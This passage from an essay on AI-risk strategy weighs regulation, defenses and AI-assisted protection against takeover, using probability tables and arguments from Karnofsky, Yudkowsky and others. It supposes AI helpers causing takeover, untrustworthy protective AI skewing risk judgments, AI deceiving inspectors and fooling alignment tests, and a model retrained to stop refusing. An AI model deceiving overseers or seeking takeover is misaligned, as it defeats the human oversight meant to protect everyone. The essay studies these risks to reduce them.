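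Suppose n owners have AI strong enough for such an attack, and each has a small independent chance q of carrying one out in a given year. The yearly risk is about n × q. With q at 0.1%, ten owners create a risk of about 1% a year, while a thousand owners make an attack more likely than not within a year. If better defenses halve q every five years but the number of owners doubles every two years, the total risk grows by about 23% a year. If the number of owners doubles only every ten years, the risk falls by about 7% a year. A combined plan therefore has to improve defenses faster than powerful AI spreads.

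Answering Byrnes in *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky gives reasons to think q could be very small. People who want to cause widespread destruction, even at their own expense, have appeared from time to time, but none has managed anything on this scale alone. If aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones, even a small number of surviving humans might be enough to stop a takeover. A misaligned AI that expected to lose in the end would also have less reason to attack.

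The historical evidence is weaker than it looks because none of the people involved had an AI that could design weapons for them. The point about survivors does not help much either, since a plan that relies on a few survivors has already failed to prevent a catastrophe.

Developers could train AI to refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky suggests that what a system agrees to do might depend on who is asking, just as some weapons are available only to people with an official role. But someone with a copy of the model can probably train it to stop refusing, so he also considers political solutions. An international agency might broker an enforceable agreement among the major powers about who governs what, or a company like Magma might help one well-intentioned coalition become dominant. The agreement would need inspections for as long as a secret build-up remained possible. A dominant coalition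 would bring back the danger of concentrated power, even if no single decisive act had created it.

### Where a combined plan can fail

A combined plan depends on people using the time gained through regulation to build protection. The companies that paused in 2026 mainly repaired weaknesses in their own security and monitoring. Such repairs are necessary, but they don't protect anyone from a careless developer elsewhere. If nobody builds wider protection during a slowdown, the plan amounts to regulation alone.

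Defenses can also arrive late, especially if people have to install them in every building. A state may stay outside the agreement and keep building dangerous systems. Finally, the AI systems that provide the protection may be untrustworthy. This failure is the hardest to notice, because the same systems would help people judge whether the risk had fallen. Governments might then relax the rules when they most needed them.

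The table adds these failures one at a time to the combined plan from the thirty-year example.

| What happens | Chance of survival over thirty years |
|---|---|
| The combined plan works | 93% |
| The yearly risk stays at 1% for ten years before it starts to halve | 85% |
| The AI helpers have a 10% chance of causing a takeover themselves | 84% |
| A state outside the agreement adds a risk of 0.5% a year | 80% |
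| A fast takeoff brings a 25% risk before the plan begins | 70% |

The risk from the outside state adds up over time, because nothing the other states do lowers it. After a century, the chance of survival in that row would be about 56%.

If all four failures happened together, the chance of survival over thirty years under the combined plan would be 49%. That is lower than the 55% for regulation alone, but an outside state and a fast takeoff would also reduce that 55% to about 36%. On these figures, the combined plan remains the better choice unless using powerful AI for protection is much more dangerous than the example assumes.

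*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends that companies publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require them to have plans for different takeoff speeds. If each of Carlsmith's five steps had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. If each step also had a fallback that worked half the time, the chance would rise to 59%. For the third and fourth steps, the obvious fallback is to stop if the AI's work turns out to be unreliable, but this is possible only if governments have already created the means to do it.

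### Whether small gains add up

Yudkowsky replies to all such plans that small improvements are nearly worthless when the chance of success is tiny. He pictures success as a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. If humanity is near the bottom, he argues, doubling its chance of survival still leaves it near 0%.

His argument can be stated exactly using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On a logistic curve, equal improvements multiply the odds by the same factor. The table shows what happens if each improvement doubles the odds.

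| Chance of success at first | After one improvement | After ten improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 51% |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.1% |

Someone who starts from a 50% chance of success has good reason to make even one improvement, but someone who starts from one in a million gains almost nothing from ten and will reasonably look for something drastic. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky answers that people aren't stuck at the bottom of the curve, so every improvement helps. He thinks takeover is a specific enough event that the burden of proof is on those who consider it nearly certain, and he has not seen arguments that meet it. The third row also weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion for a moderate pessimist, since ten real improvements would raise a 0.1% chance to about even.

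But the improvements have to be real and separate. Suppose forty measures each remove 5% of whatever risk remains, leaving 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, of the original risk. If all forty affect only the same 60% of the risk, they leave 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.13, or about 48%, and forty more of the same kind would only lower that to about 41%. Better software and cleaner air could reduce the risk within that 60% without helping to solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

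Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, suspect that plans to let AI solve alignment step by step assume that alignment gets solved partway through, without explaining how. Christiano concedes part of the point. He thinks earlier AI systems could considerably delay the moment when a failure of alignment becomes fatal, but not forever. In his view, the small gains from these systems give people more time to find a solution to alignment, which they will still need.

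Karnofsky replies that imperfect protection can still help, just as a bed net full of holes still keeps out many mosquitoes. He thinks most great successes, including the eradication of smallpox, looked like a mess from close up. But vaccinators who missed an outbreak could come back and try again, while humanity might not survive a single AI takeover. People can still retry much of the early work in a combined plan. As long as no existing AI is able to take over, inspectors can replace a meter that fails and researchers can discard a bad safety method. The number of attempts people get before an AI can take over depends on how fast takeoff is.

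There seem to be many things to try. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, better information security, and successful, careful AI projects. He admits that the last is highly controversial, because many people concerned about AI think such projects do more harm than good. More recently, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, said the field has gone from frustrating theory to many concrete projects with clear goals. A long list of projects makes it easier to find ten real improvements, but those improvements may not reduce the part of the risk that matters most.

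Partial measures can come close to preventing every AI takeover if they fail independently, though Yudkowsky could still object that somebody has to stop the last careless project and that no collection of partial measures will do it. Suppose inspectors stop 90% of dangerous projects, cheap alignment methods make 90% of the others safe, and defenses defeat 90% of the misaligned systems that remain. Only one dangerous project in a thousand would then lead to a takeover.

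But suppose 2% of the projects produce an AI that can deceive the inspectors, fool the alignment tests and overwhelm the defenses. At least 20 projects in a thousand would then lead to a takeover, however many ordinary failures the three measures prevented. Many small gains can replace a pivotal act when the AI systems are weaker than this. If an AI could defeat every measure at once, the gains help only if they stop anyone from building it until people know how to align it.
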